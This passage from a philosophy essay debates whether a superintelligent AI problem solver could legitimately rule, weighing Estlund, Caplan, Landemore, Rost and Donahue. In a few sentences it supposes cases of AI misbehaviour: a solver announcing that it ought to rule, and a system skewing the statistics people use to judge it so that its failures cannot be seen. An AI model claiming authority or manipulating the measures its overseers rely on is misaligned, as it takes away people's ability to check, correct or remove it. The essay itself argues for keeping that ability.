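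On the narrower reading, one can accept both Bostrom and Estlund. Suppose a solver predicts that a river will flood part of a town. The residents should believe it, since it is more likely to be right than they are. But the accuracy of the forecast doesn't settle who may send the police to clear the houses. Citizens who accept both views would normally vote for whatever the solver recommends, if they share its goal. Its recommendations would then bind people because the town had adopted them. If the town refused, it would be making a mistake, but the solver would have no right to overrule it.

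The combination is less comfortable if the solver announces that it ought to rule. Under Bostrom's principle, applied to moral questions, people should believe this too. But the announcement would only be evidence that the solver had authority. Something else would have to give it that authority, just as a historian's word is evidence that two kings signed a treaty, but the kings had to sign it.

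The economist Bryan Caplan, who puts outcomes first, replies to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better justification for authority than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's argument is circular. If popularity doesn't determine which views are reasonable, then many of the public's views may not be reasonable, and objections based on them wouldn't count. This criticism is fair, because Estlund's argument depends heavily on a boundary between reasonable and unreasonable views that he hasn't drawn.

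A stronger reply uses Estlund's own theory. He argues that democratic laws bind citizens who never agreed to them, because it would be wrong for them to refuse if asked. In his view, everyone has a duty to help secure just laws, and democracy is the best generally acceptable way to do so. In a dissertation on this argument, Hall objects that such a duty would bind people to whichever procedure secures just laws better, democratic or not. Estlund can answer that reasonable people could still reject the better procedure. That answer is strong against rule by human experts, because educated people may share biases that nobody has yet thought to check for.

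Estlund's argument against rule by experts might fail against the solver. He only conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could win the agreement of all reasonable points of view, and he writes in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. If doubting the solver became as unreasonable as doubting an engineer's arithmetic, general acceptance could be that answer. Estlund therefore shows that superiority alone would not entitle the solver to rule, but not that it could never rule legitimately.

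### An adviser that nobody can check

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Landemore's argument is one of his examples. He thinks it concerns diversity among people who share a cognitive architecture. Whether the advantage extends to an agent different in kind from human collectives, he writes, "remains unaddressed".

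The Hong–Page model distinguishes agents only by where their searches end, so an agent's architecture matters only if it affects whether the model's assumptions hold. A mind very different from a human one might get stuck in places where people don't, which would give people more to correct. It might also propose improvements that people can't recognize. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

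Someone who puts outcomes first can reply that an open question is no argument for keeping people in charge. If Landemore's supporters want to rely on the diversity advantage, they have to show that it holds against a near-perfect problem solver. This reply is right about the burden of proof, but the same uncertainty is also a reason not to hand over power irreversibly.

Rost mainly argues against a modest arrangement in which a superintelligence governs a limited area, humans can suspend it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. He finds that even if the superintelligence tries to do its job, the arrangement fails four of his six tests for structural reasons. One is freedom from domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as no one having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in one's life. By this definition, a kind master still dominates a slave, and a superintelligence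 would dominate people who couldn't effectively override it, however well it behaved.

Rost calls the appeal to outcomes the strongest case for AI governance, but he thinks it leads to a regress. To judge the results independently, people need adequate measures of success, and only the superintelligence may understand whether the measures are adequate. The best answer is that people can notice gross failures, such as a famine, without superhuman abilities, and these failures matter most for deciding whether to remove a ruler. Rost would point out that the system could influence the statistics, and change the world so much that no one could tell what would have happened without it. His regress is therefore a stronger objection to fine comparisons than to judgments about disasters, as long as people can still see a disaster and act on it. Anyone who defends AI rule by its outcomes has their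 own reason to preserve that ability, since a ruler nobody can remove is dangerous if it goes wrong.

A democracy could keep the system as an adviser, but citizens might then never use their formal power to overrule it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but did not let the program determine the sentence. Rost thinks this division works because judges can still form their own opinion, and he doubts that it would survive if the system were far more capable than the people it advised. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the same worry, asking who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considers superintelligent.

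On the outcomes-first view, citizens shouldn't use their right to refuse the adviser's advice if the adviser really is always right. For Estlund, a right that people have good reason not to exercise is still a right, as when a patient could refuse an operation but sensibly doesn't. But citizens who haven't refused any advice for thirty years may no longer know how to refuse it.

### What a people achieves

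In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the "Collective Moral Achievement Objection".

If the citizens of a slaveholding country argue for decades and finally vote for abolition, the country has done something it can be proud of. If an AI had imposed abolition, the slaves would be just as free, and individuals could still have behaved bravely or decently, but the country as a whole would only have obeyed. Donahue's objection to this loss applies even if the AI is a perfect solver, which makes it very different from Landemore's argument.

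The obvious objection is that if the AI would have freed the slaves thirty years earlier, they spent another thirty years enslaved so that the country could end slavery itself. Hardly anyone would tell them that it was worth it. This objection seems right when the stakes are this high, because a people's moral record can't be important enough to justify prolonging the wrongs they later take credit for ending.

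Donahue could limit his claim to less urgent decisions, since he asks only for an adequate opportunity, not control of every decision. A country might let the solver handle epidemics while its citizens decide how to commemorate a war or how much to give to poorer countries. But the solver would then make the decisions that could do the most harm, including many of those for which people most wanted democracy.

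Unlike Estlund's objection, his also applies when citizens freely vote for whatever the solver advises. Estlund has no complaint about this, because the citizens keep their authority. But a student who copies every answer hasn't achieved much, even if nobody forced her to copy. Similarly, if moral achievement requires people to work out for themselves what is right, a country could lose it while still holding free elections.
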